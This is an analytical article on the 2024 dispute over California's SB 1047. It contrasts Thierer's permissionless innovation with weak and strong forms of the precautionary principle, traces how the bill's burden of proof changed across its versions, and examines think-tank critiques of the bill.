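# Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle in the 2024 fight over California's SB 1047

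## What are permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle?

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February. It would have placed duties on the developers of such models before training and before release, to prevent mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage, and comparably serious harms. The final version applied mainly to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

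Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, backed the bill, as did Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of its sponsors. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Other critics, from the free-market think tanks R Street Institute, Abundance Institute, Mercatus Center and Cato Institute, judged the bill by an idea called permissionless innovation. They objected that it applied the precautionary principle, by which they meant that it made developers prove their models safe before anyone had shown them to be dangerous. Supporters answered that the bill asked for little more than reasonable care. The two sides disagreed partly about the text of the bill and partly about the meaning of the two terms, which are both much older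 than the bill.

### "Innovation allowed"

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who spent years at Mercatus and later moved to R Street, wrote the standard statement of permissionless innovation. *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2014) begins with what he calls the permission question, which is whether the creators of a new technology must seek public officials' approval before they develop and deploy it. Thierer answers that they should not have to. Unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, he argues, people should by default be free to experiment with new technologies and business models, and society can address any problems later. He calls the opposite answer the precautionary principle, and defines it as the belief that governments should curtail or disallow innovations until their developers can prove that they will not cause any harm to individuals,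 groups, cultural norms or traditions.

The two positions differ on who bears the burden of proof. In law, that burden covers both who must produce the evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The second matters more for a new technology, because early evidence is nearly always inconclusive. Thierer puts the burden on those who favor precautionary regulation. They must explain why officials should stop an experiment before it has done any damage, and if they cannot, the experiment continues.

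Thierer is less clear about how heavy the burden of proof should be. In the preface to *Permissionless Innovation*, he asks for a compelling case that serious harm will come. A few pages into the second edition (2016), he wants "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm" before policymakers restrict anything. In 2017 remarks on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he accepts evidence of "concrete potential harm." A danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone can't pass the test of actual harm, however good the reasons for expecting it, but laboratory results might well establish concrete potential harm. Much of the argument over AI catastrophes is about dangers that might pass the second test but not the first.

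In the second edition, Thierer also adds that permissionless innovation "is not an absolutist position that denies any role for government". He describes it as an aspiration about where debates should begin, and accepts that some precaution may sometimes be necessary after a rigorous benefit-cost analysis, especially where the harm would be catastrophic.

Thierer (2023), in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, a study for R Street, applied the framework to AI in sharper language. He argues that the law would treat AI systems as "guilty until proven innocent" under the precautionary principle, and as innocent until proven guilty under permissionless innovation. He also calls the precautionary approach "unlawfulness by default", a phrase from Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale, two law professors who favor regulation. He was criticizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding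 document that the Biden White House issued in October 2022, whose recommendations included extensive testing of AI systems before deployment. Thierer accepts such testing as a voluntary practice but objects to requiring it by law, because he expects a requirement to cause delay and paperwork and to give a product's opponents a veto.

This literature relies heavily on a courtroom metaphor that fits only loosely. A criminal court judges what a person has already done, and a wrong conviction takes away that person's liberty. A regulator has to judge what a product might do, often to people who never agreed to use it, and a wrong refusal delays the product or keeps it off the market. That loss can be very large, as Thierer insists, but it isn't obvious that a machine deserves the same presumption of innocence as a defendant. The case for permissionless innovation as the default has to rest on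 its consequences, which is where Thierer puts most of his effort.

### Born free, born captive

Thierer's main evidence is historical. He recounts that for most of the twentieth century, American telephone companies and broadcasters worked under operating licenses, price controls and service requirements, many of them administered by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Newer industries such as cable, satellite and wireless were "born in regulatory captivity", since a regulator and many rules already existed when they began. Computing was "born free" because no agency was in charge of it and only the common law and general consumer protection law applied. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates could therefore launch a new computer or program without a license.

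He gives several examples of the harm captivity did. In the 1950s the FCC steered television licenses away from national networks in the name of local programming. DuMont could not establish itself as a national network, and viewers waited another thirty years for Fox. In 1959 an economist proposed at an FCC hearing that the government auction the airwaves and was met with laughter. The commission adopted auctions only in the 1990s. Under the telephone monopoly, innovation was often limited to longer cords and handsets in new colors.

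The internet began under restriction too. According to Thierer, a 1982 handbook at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned students that sending commercial or political email over ARPAnet, the government network from which the internet grew, was illegal. In the 1990s the Clinton administration opened the network to commerce. Congress passed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which left the internet almost entirely alone apart from Section 230, which protects online services from liability for what other people post on them. In July 1997 the Clinton White House published its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, declaring that the private sector should lead and that innovation and lower prices would come from a market-driven arena, not a regulated industry. Clinton told the heads of federal agencies to follow those principles in whatever they did about electronic commerce (White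 House, *Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents*, 1997). Thierer cites government statistics showing that by 2021 the digital economy accounted for $2.41 trillion of value added, 10.3 percent of American output.

This is a good argument against licensing an industry without need. As evidence about safety rules it is weaker. On Thierer's own telling the telephone and broadcasting rules existed to serve a vague "public interest" and in practice shielded incumbents from competition. Nobody kept DuMont off the air because its programs might injure somebody. The ARPAnet restriction likewise had nothing to do with hazard: it was a condition on the use of a network that the government had paid for. And the figure of 10.3 percent measures how large the sector became, which leaves open how much of that growth came from the policy and how much from cheap processors, a big home market or the public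 money behind the original network. (The 1997 Framework itself acknowledged that government had helped to finance the internet's early development.)

The book's medical examples are more relevant, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does require proof of safety before sale. Thierer quotes Tim Chang, a venture capitalist at the Mayfield Fund, who says he runs away when a business plan mentions FDA approval, and Sergey Brin of Google, who says the regulatory burden would dissuade many entrepreneurs. There is no reason to doubt these accounts of investment that did not happen, but a full assessment would also count the injuries that premarket review prevented, which investors are poorly placed to judge.

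### Trial without error

The Berkeley political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an older and more general argument against precaution. On 1 April 1979, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter to the journal *American Scientist* defending an article in which he had called "no risk" the highest risk of all. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) argued that the accident had not refuted him, because mistakes and accidents show only that risk is part of life.

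Nine years later, Wildavsky developed the idea in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation is a central authority's effort to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with dangers once they have appeared and to learn from them. In his medical examples, a ban on the sale of certain drugs is anticipation, and a drug industry that can produce new treatments for new diseases is resilience. He thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

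If people may do nothing until they know how it will turn out, they can do nothing at all, since often the only way to find out is to try. A rule that strict would be absurd, and few people propose it, but a rule that merely makes trying more expensive still leads fewer people to depart from existing practice. Existing practice has its own hazards, which go on hurting people whom the untried alternative might have spared. A safety rule can therefore cause deaths that nobody counts, because nobody can identify the people who would have lived without it. An introduction to his work at Contemporary Thinkers gives the example of a regulator banning a chemical that has very low toxicity and a long record of use, which manufacturers then replace with a substance they know far less about.

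The argument is also about knowledge. When many people independently take many small risks, some are harmed and everyone else learns what is dangerous, but that lesson is lost if a central regulator forbids the risks. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of the book in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says the advantage of a decentralized society is that it lets danger "show its head" before committing itself to a response.

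Wildavsky's argument depends on several conditions. The trials must be numerous and individually small, the errors must be visible and traceable to their causes, and enough people must survive to learn from them. Where these conditions hold, as they mostly do for consumer gadgets and websites, his case is hard to answer. He did not think that they always hold, and agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Other premises are also open to dispute. Rothenberg (1993), in *Social Strategy and Tactics in the Search for Safety*, singled out for examination the effects of wealth on health, the market's role in driving social trial and error, and the fairness of adding up gains and losses that fall on different people. The fairness question is awkward for any defense of trial and error, since the people harmed by an error are often not the ones who ran the trial.

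### Precaution in its own texts

Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, so his definition is best compared with wording that its advocates have signed. The idea goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or principle of foresight, in German environmental law of the 1970s. Its best-known formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The governments at Rio agreed that a "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage.

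Principle 15 applies only when the threatened damage is serious or irreversible. It covers only cost-effective measures, and each state is to apply it according to its capabilities. Within those limits, unsettled science is not an excuse for inaction. The principle does not assign the burden of proof. A government that wants to restrict a pesticide under Principle 15 still has to identify the threat and defend the measure, but it does not have to wait for complete proof. The principle therefore lowers the amount of evidence needed to justify a restriction without changing who must provide it. This is the weak form of the precautionary principle.

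The classic statement of the strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American environmental organization, and several partners brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, officials and activists at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's conference center in Wisconsin. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reports two sentences that the participants agreed on. The first says that when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment, people should take precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect. This is close to the Rio Declaration but omits the words "serious or irreversible" and "cost-effective". The second sentence is new, and places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".

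In their own commentary, the organizers complained that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims with the difficult task of proving that a product had injured them. They wanted those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness and answer for the damage if they were wrong. The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) adopted the same reversal of the burden of proof, alongside a version of the Rio sentence that omits the word "cost-effective". Howard's *Eight Tenets of Precaution*, a commentary on Wingspread, reworded the second sentence to place the burden on the proponent of a "technological activity", which brings it closer to the disputes that Thierer writes about.

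| | Permissionless innovation | Weak precaution (Rio) | Strong precaution (Wingspread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What justifies a restriction | A compelling case that serious harm will follow | A threat of serious or irreversible damage, short of certainty | A threat of harm to health or the environment, short of certainty |
| Who has to make the case | Whoever wants the restriction | Whoever wants the restriction | Whoever wants to go ahead |
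| If the evidence is inconclusive | The activity goes ahead | The government may still act, if the measure is worth its cost | The activity waits |

Permissionless innovation and weak precaution both put the burden of proof on those who want to regulate, but they disagree about how much evidence is enough to meet it. Only strong precaution moves the burden to the innovator. "Guilty until proven innocent" is therefore a fair, if unfriendly, description of Wingspread but a wrong one of Rio. Thierer's definition of the precautionary principle goes further than Wingspread, whose participants were concerned with health and the environment and did not ask inventors to prove that a product would leave cultural norms undisturbed. A law can be precautionary in the weak sense, which most governments have endorsed, without shifting the burden of proof to the innovator, which is the think tanks' main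 objection.

### The ground between the defaults

Thierer has conceded much of this. In his 2017 remarks on Technology Liberation Front, he called permissionless innovation a "peculiar new term" and found its origins obscure and its definitions loose. People sometimes credit the phrase to Grace Hopper, the computer scientist and rear admiral, who liked to say that it is easier to get forgiveness than permission, but she does not seem to have used the phrase itself. People who do use it rarely call for abolishing any law or agency. Thierer suggested that they usually mean something like "don't rush to regulate".

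On this account, permissionless innovation is a default that leans toward allowing innovation. It rests on four claims: innovation matters more than anything else for long-run human well-being; people learn by trial and error; innovation should be constrained only as a last resort and on evidence of concrete potential harm; and, where a policy is needed, flexible responses to actual problems are nearly always better than controls in advance. Each claim can be held more or less strongly, and a person could accept the second while doubting the first.

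The precautionary principle is no more rigid than permissionless innovation. Thierer said it comes in many versions, and that its opponents often object less to what it prescribes than to what it leaves out, such as when to apply it and how to weigh its drawbacks. He added that neither camp has an agreed account of what counts as technological harm, which makes the burden of proof hard to meet whichever side carries it. He thought that in practice the two camps were converging on soft law, meaning best practices, codes of conduct and negotiated guidelines that no court enforces. The Obama administration had relied on these for driverless cars, drones, facial recognition and AI. Thierer recalled a public conversation with Wendell Wallach, a bioethicist who worries far more than he does about technology slipping out of control. They began from opposite philosophies and ended up recommending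 much the same arrangements.

The choice of default still matters because it decides the cases where the evidence is inconclusive, and those are the cases people fight over. But statutes seldom adopt either default in its pure form, and labeling a statute "permissionless" or "precautionary" does not settle how it distributes the burden of proof.

### Before the harm and after it

The debate also involves a second distinction, often confused with the first, between ex ante and ex post rules. Ex ante rules, such as licenses, premarket approval, mandatory tests and impact assessments, apply before any harm occurs. Ex post rules, such as negligence suits, penalties for deception and recalls of defective products, apply afterward. Thierer's tables summarizing his two visions list ex ante solutions in the precautionary column and ex post solutions in the permissionless one. For AI, he would rely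 on torts, contracts, class actions, the Federal Trade Commission's policing of unfair and deceptive practices, and the power of regulators of cars, medicines and consumer products to order recalls. He expects these remedies to improve conduct in advance as well, since a firm that fears a lawsuit or losing customers has reason to make its product safer.

Ex ante rules do not always reverse the burden of proof, and ex post rules are not always light. A legislature that requires seat belts in every new car after studying accident figures has met the burden itself, and the carmaker has to prove only that the belts are there. Thierer warns of "ex-post liability threats" alongside compliance costs, and he calls Section 230, which removed a large class of lawsuits, the lynchpin of the growth of online platforms. The internet of the 1990s, his model for AI, therefore had relief from much liability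 as well as freedom from prior permission. This makes it a poor test of whether courts can deal with harms afterwards, because Congress had largely prevented them from hearing claims over what users posted.

The United Nations' Rio Declaration also combines ex post and ex ante measures. It calls on states to develop liability law for victims of pollution, which is ex post. The principle two after the precautionary one requires an environmental impact assessment of any proposed activity likely to do significant damage, which is ex ante.

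Impact assessment best illustrates the middle ground, because both sides cite the same American example. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write a statement of environmental effects before they undertake a major project. According to SEHN, the organizers at Wingspread cited these statements as an example of precaution already in American policy. Thierer cites NEPA as a warning against mandatory audits of algorithms. He reports that the statements once ran to a few pages but now average more than 600, plus appendices of over 1,000 pages, and take four and a half years on average to complete. NEPA requires only a study, not proof that a project is harmless, and the agency may go ahead once the study is done. Thierer objects to the time, the expense and the openings that the process gives to opponents, and these objections would apply even if the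 burden of proof had never shifted. A duty to test and report before acting can therefore be slow and expensive without being strong precaution, which also requires the developer to show that the activity is safe and bars it from proceeding if it cannot.

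## What did SB 1047 require a developer to show, and when?

SB 1047's requirements for developers changed repeatedly during the seven months the legislature worked on it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions, from the bill Wiener introduced on 7 February to the text dated 3 September that went to the governor. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) records that the Senate made the first five sets of amendments and the Assembly the other five. The amendments changed which models the bill covered, what a developer had to show and how firmly, and what happened if the developer was wrong, so a description of the requirements may apply to only some versions.

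### February: the positive safety determination

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train in 2024, and any model likely to match such a model on standard benchmarks. It also covered models that fell short on a particular benchmark but had similar general ability. Training cost was not a criterion.

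Before starting to train a model, the developer had to determine whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It could do so only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a reasonable safety margin and for changes that people might later make to the model.

A model had a hazardous capability if it could enable mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, or a comparable threat. The harm also had to be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, which is a test of marginal risk. But a capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model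 (trained it further on new data) to bring it out.

A developer could take one shortcut and make the determination if its model would do worse on every relevant benchmark than either a model outside the bill's scope that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination. This helped companies following the leaders, but not a company trying to build the most capable model yet.

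A developer that made the determination had to certify the basis for it, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, a new office the bill would have created in the state's Department of Technology. Whether the penalty could apply to honest mistakes became a separate dispute.

The determination exempted a developer from the bill's other duties. A developer that could not make it could still train the model, but had to protect the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down, follow official guidance and industry best practice, and write a safety and security protocol setting out its planned tests and safeguards. After training, it had to test the model and see whether it could now make the determination. If it still could not, it had to put safeguards in place before any commercial or public use, certify its compliance every year, and report safety incidents within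 72 hours. The bill also barred it from training or releasing a model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Under this second route, the protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" either that the developer would not produce a model with a hazardous capability or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. Before training began, the protocol also had to specify the tests and results that would be enough to rule out a hazardous capability.

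Enforcement was up to the Attorney General, who "shall" sue on reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the act. A court could fine the developer up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. It could also award damages, order a full shutdown, or issue an injunction, including one to delete the model. Only injunctions and similar preventive orders required harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer could be fined for a defective protocol that had hurt nobody.

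### Spring: a duty becomes an option

The Senate amended the bill on 16 April and gave it its final title, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024). The amendment replaced the positive safety determination with a "limited duty exemption". It also changed "shall" to "may", so developers were no longer required to determine whether their models qualified. The test for qualifying was the same as in February, including the words "reasonably exclude the possibility".

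The change had limited effect, because a developer that did not seek the exemption under the April version still had to perform all the other duties, as did a developer that failed to make the determination under the February version. The same amendments also let the Attorney General decide whether to sue.

Under an earlier spring amendment, a developer that wrongly exempted its model in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met all the duties. But an exemption was unreasonable if the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk, including any risk that another developer of a comparable model had identified by the time of release. The clause did not require the other developer to have published its findings. By April, the penalty of perjury applied to the certificates that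 developers filed after training and every year, whereas the February version had applied it only to the certificate filed before training.

The Senate passed the bill on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's page on the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### June: a price threshold, and no more exemption

The Assembly's first amendments, in the California Legislature's print of 5 June, narrowed the bill's scope. A covered model now had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power at average cloud prices. The amendments removed the clause covering cheaper models of similar performance. To qualify for the exemption, a developer now had to provide reasonable assurance that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. A new definition added that reasonable assurance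 "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The bill had used reasonable assurance as the standard for the protocol since February, so the amendment brought the exemption into line with the protocol.

That exemption lasted another two weeks. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the 18 June hearing, proposed to abolish it. The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and complained of a "perpetual catch-22" in which a developer could not judge a model without training it and could not train it without judging it first. In fact, a developer could train a model without the exemption if it accepted the bill's other duties. But the committee agreed that it was confusing to ask for an assessment of a model that did not exist yet. It also argued that there was little reason for a bill that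 treated models above a certain size as inherently risky to exempt some of them altogether.

So the Chamber's objection helped to remove the only exemption from the bill's main duties. After that, the bill required every developer of a covered model to write a protocol and assess its risks. The committee estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power that would bring them under the bill, so the burden would fall only on future models.

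The committee also changed the bill's focus from hazardous capabilities to critical harms. A protocol now had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an *unreasonable risk* of causing or enabling a critical harm. A model with a dangerous ability could still pass if the safeguards around it were good enough. The February version had allowed this as one of two alternatives, and in June it became the general rule.

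The bill also dropped its earlier test of marginal risk. As the committee read that test, the bill might not have covered a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its maker could as easily have used a knife. The bill replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for harms that came from information already publicly accessible.

Two other June changes made the bill stricter. Earlier versions had told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting a dictionary, the committee decided that the word arguably required only an effort at self-restraint, and substituted a flat prohibition. It also proposed that, from 2028, a developer obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. No other provision in the bill's history came as close to prior permission, although an auditor, not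 the state, would have granted it. A later text from that summer, reproduced by the bill tracker Plural Policy, replaced the certificate with an annual audit beginning in 2028 but kept the perjury provision and the Frontier Model Division.

### August: from assurance to care

Wiener announced his final large package of amendments on 15 August, and they appeared in print on the 19th. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarized them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The most important amendment replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Reasonable assurance meant having good grounds for confidence that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk, whereas a developer could take reasonable care and still be unsure how things would turn out. Calvin explained that the standard changed because models can behave unexpectedly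 and nobody can foresee every harm. Californians already owed one another ordinary care under section 1714 of the Civil Code, as the Senate Judiciary Committee had noted in its analysis of the bill that spring.

The package dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and moved its main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency, under a Board of Frontier Models that grew from five members to nine. Developers would file signed "statements of compliance" with the Attorney General, no longer under penalty of perjury. They would have to identify a testing procedure before training, but could wait until just before deployment to record the specific tests and results. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning an existing model would have no duties under the bill.

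Other revisions made the bill stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, where earlier versions had required them to send these to the division. The version that passed moved the start of annual audits from 2028 to 2026. It also broadened the ban on release at unreasonable risk. The committee's June wording had covered commercial or public use, but the California Legislature's final, enrolled text applied the ban to any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A company that used a covered model only for its own engineers would therefore have had the same duties as one that sold it.

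The August amendments would still have let the Attorney General sue before anyone was hurt. They moved the requirement of harm or an imminent threat from injunctions to the percentage fine. For injunctions, Calvin pointed to existing California law, which allows them only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could have collected the fine only if the violation posed an imminent threat.

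The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's version the next day. Kris Yotam's wiki, which is not an official record, gives the votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. FastDemocracy also shows 48 Assembly votes in favor. The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings.

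| Version | Who is covered | What the developer must show | Standard | When | To whom | Penalty for error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February, introduced | Models above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance | No hazardous capability, or else a protocol that prevents critical harm | "Reasonably exclude" for the determination; reasonable assurance for the protocol | Before training, and again after it | Frontier Model Division | Perjury on the first certificate; fine of up to 10%, then 30%, of development cost without labor, with no harm needed |
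| 16 April, Senate | Much the same | The same, but seeking the exemption is optional | The same | The same | The same | The same fines; perjury on more certificates; relief for good-faith errors |
| 5 June, Assembly | Models above 10^26 operations that also cost over $100 million | The same | Reasonable assurance for both routes | The same | The same | The same |
| 18 June, committee proposal | The same, plus fine-tuned versions using at least 3 × 10^25 operations | No unreasonable risk of critical harm; no exemption | Reasonable assurance | Before training, and before use or release | Frontier Model Division; an accredited auditor from 2028 | Perjury; the same fines |
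| 3 September, enrolled | The same, but fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | A published protocol, recorded tests, working safeguards | Reasonable care | Before training, before use or release, then yearly | Attorney General and, with redactions, the public | No perjury; fine of up to 10%, then 30%, of computing cost, only after harm or imminent threat |

### One developer under the final text

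Suppose the bill had become law, and in 2026 a company planned to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. The computing power would cost $150 million at average cloud prices. Both figures are above the bill's thresholds, so this would be a covered model.

SB 1047 required a developer to have three things in place before training began: reasonable cybersecurity that took account of sophisticated attackers, the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, and a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that would amount to reasonable care, a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down, and a way to account for changes people made after training. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the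 protocol, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. It could then start training immediately, without anyone approving the protocol. If the developer rented a computing cluster, the operator had to check the developer's identity, how it was paying and whether it intended to train a covered model.

Before a company released a model or used it for anything beyond evaluation, SB 1047 required it to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The company had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Suppose the tests showed that, with its refusals switched off, the model could guide a biology graduate toward making a dangerous pathogen, in more detail than an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The company could still release the model, but it had to take reasonable care over safeguards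 and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions to the model. The bill prohibited use or release only if an unreasonable risk remained after that, and it did not define "unreasonable". A company that intended to publish the model's weights would have had a harder case to make, because anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards.

Within 30 days of a model's first use or release, the developer's chief technology officer or someone more senior must sign a statement of compliance for the Attorney General. The statement must assess the risk that the protocol may not be enough. The developer must file a new statement every year while the model remains in use. An independent auditor checks the developer's compliance annually and reports any failings, but does not decide whether the model may stay on the market.

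SB 1047 required a developer to notify the Attorney General within 72 hours of learning that a model's weights had been stolen, that the model had acted autonomously, that the controls on it had critically failed, or that someone had used it without authorization to cause critical harm. The requirement applied only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

The company's responsibility is less clear if a customer fine-tunes the model for $2 million and makes it more dangerous. The customer is not a developer under the bill. The company is responsible for "derivatives" of its model, but the final definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the customer's version is neither a new covered model nor a derivative. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* treats the original developer as responsible for such versions, which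 is probably what the drafters intended. Even under the literal reading, the company would have to consider whether its own model had materially enabled the harm.

Now suppose that something goes wrong and the Attorney General sues. The bill did not displace the ordinary rule of civil litigation, under which the party that sues has to prove its claim, normally as more likely than not. To collect the percentage fine, the Attorney General would have to establish several things:

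- The company was the developer of a covered model.
- It broke one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards.
- The violation caused death, bodily harm, damage to property or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

thezvi describes the fine as following from a violation that causes or materially enables critical harm, but the condition in the enrolled text is easier to meet, since it does not require mass casualties or $500 million of damage. For this company the fine could reach $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one. Damages could come on top, including punitive damages.

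To decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, the court would consider the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how it compared with rivals' protocols for similar models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so matching the rest of the industry would help the company but not guarantee that it won. Much of the evidence would come from the company's own protocol, test records and audit reports, and from employees, whom the bill protected if they reported violations to the state.

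### Who lost if the evidence was inconclusive?

Every version of SB 1047 placed one of the two parts of the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence, on the developer. That duty widened in June, when the bill dropped the exemption and required every covered developer to produce a protocol and a risk assessment. It became more public in August.

The risk of losing on inconclusive evidence shifted between versions of the bill. From February to early June, the developer bore it. A developer seeking exemption from the main duties did not qualify if its tests could not settle whether a model came close to a hazardous capability, because it had not excluded that possibility or, under the later wording, had not given reasonable assurance. A developer that followed the main duties instead needed a protocol that provided reasonable assurance before training began, so training would have been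 unlawful if nobody could tell whether the planned safeguards would hold. In court the Attorney General would still have had to prove a violation, but that meant proving that the developer lacked good grounds for confidence, which is far easier than proving that a model is dangerous. The Wingspread statement's reversal of the burden reasonably describes this arrangement, except that the developer had to reach reasonable assurance, not certainty.

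The June rewrite kept that structure and made it universal. But it lowered the standard, because a developer now had to give assurance about unreasonable risk rather than capability.

Under the enrolled text, the burden of proof would have fallen mostly on the state. If experts disagreed about whether the $150 million model was dangerous, and the company had tested it diligently and guarded it sensibly, the Attorney General would have lost. The state would also have had to prove the danger to enforce the release ban, which applied only "if there is an unreasonable risk". A company that skipped the tests would have been in breach whatever the model could do, but the breach would have been a failure to produce evidence.

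Negligence law weighs how bad a harm would be as well as how likely it is, so a jury might think it careless to release a model about which too little was known if the possible result was mass death. Even under the reasonable care standard, then, a developer could have lost a case over the worst harms because of unresolved doubt about its model, though the Attorney General would have had to persuade the court that releasing the model with so little known about it was unreasonable.

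## How did the think tanks argue that the bill wrote precaution into law?

The think tanks objected that SB 1047 reversed the burden of proof. No critic set out the whole argument in order, but it has four steps:

1. People can always misuse a general-purpose model, because the abilities that make it useful to everyone else make it useful to criminals too.
2. SB 1047 makes a developer wait to build such a model until the developer has shown something about how strangers might misuse it.
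3. Nobody can show that with confidence, least of all about a model that doesn't exist yet.
4. Building a large model is therefore unlawful by default, whereas the makers of earlier software could start work without showing anyone anything.

The argument depends on what the developer has to show. If it must show that nobody will do serious harm with the model, the ease of misuse makes that impossible and the conclusion follows. If it must show only that it tested the model and took sensible safeguards, a careful company can go ahead even though others may misuse the model. The argument also assumes that a developer who cannot meet the requirement has no other lawful way to proceed. The bill's text kept changing, so a complaint that fit the February version might not fit the September one.

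### Ball's post of February

Dean Ball published most of this argument in the week the bill appeared. At the time, he analyzed state and local policy at the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. But he wrote the post, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, for his own newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and noted that he was not speaking for Hoover or Stanford. He argued that the bill would "apply the precautionary principle to all AI development" and effectively outlaw new open-source models, possibly throughout the United States.

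Ball focused on the timing. A drug company has a drug to test when it must prove its product safe, but under SB 1047, he wrote, developers would have to apply the precautionary principle before they had trained the model. He found the principle in the positive safety determination, in which a developer certified that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. Ball granted that developers can forecast a model's scores on standard benchmarks fairly well, but he argued that they can't forecast every specific ability because some emerge only during training. He added that even a tested model will write a phishing email for someone who hides the email's purpose.

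Ball compared the AI developer with Apple, which could not guarantee that nobody would do substantial harm with a MacBook, particularly one it hadn't built yet. The bill's definition of a hazardous capability counted only harms that would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model. Personal computers would fail that test too, because a cyberattack is impossible without a computer, so the definition doesn't meet his objection as well as it seems to. The most persuasive part of the critics' argument is that any tool general enough to help with most tasks will help with some crimes. The comparison is weaker in its use of "guarantee", because the bill's standard, which Ball had quoted earlier in the same post, was "reasonably exclude", and that stops short of a guarantee, however strict it is.

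The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank in Washington, drew its evidence about prediction from the other side of the debate. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, published on 20 February 2024, quoted what it called the leading academic paper on regulating frontier models. That paper acknowledged that it is very difficult to predict which capabilities will emerge, and that there is no certainty even about existing systems. ITIF objected that developers would nonetheless have to certify a model's future performance under threat of perjury. People on both sides therefore accepted that nobody could predict far ahead. ITIF took this as a reason not to demand predictions, while someone who fears what might emerge could take it as a reason to prepare before training starts. More evidence that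 models are unpredictable would not help to choose between these positions, and a burden of proof exists to decide such cases.

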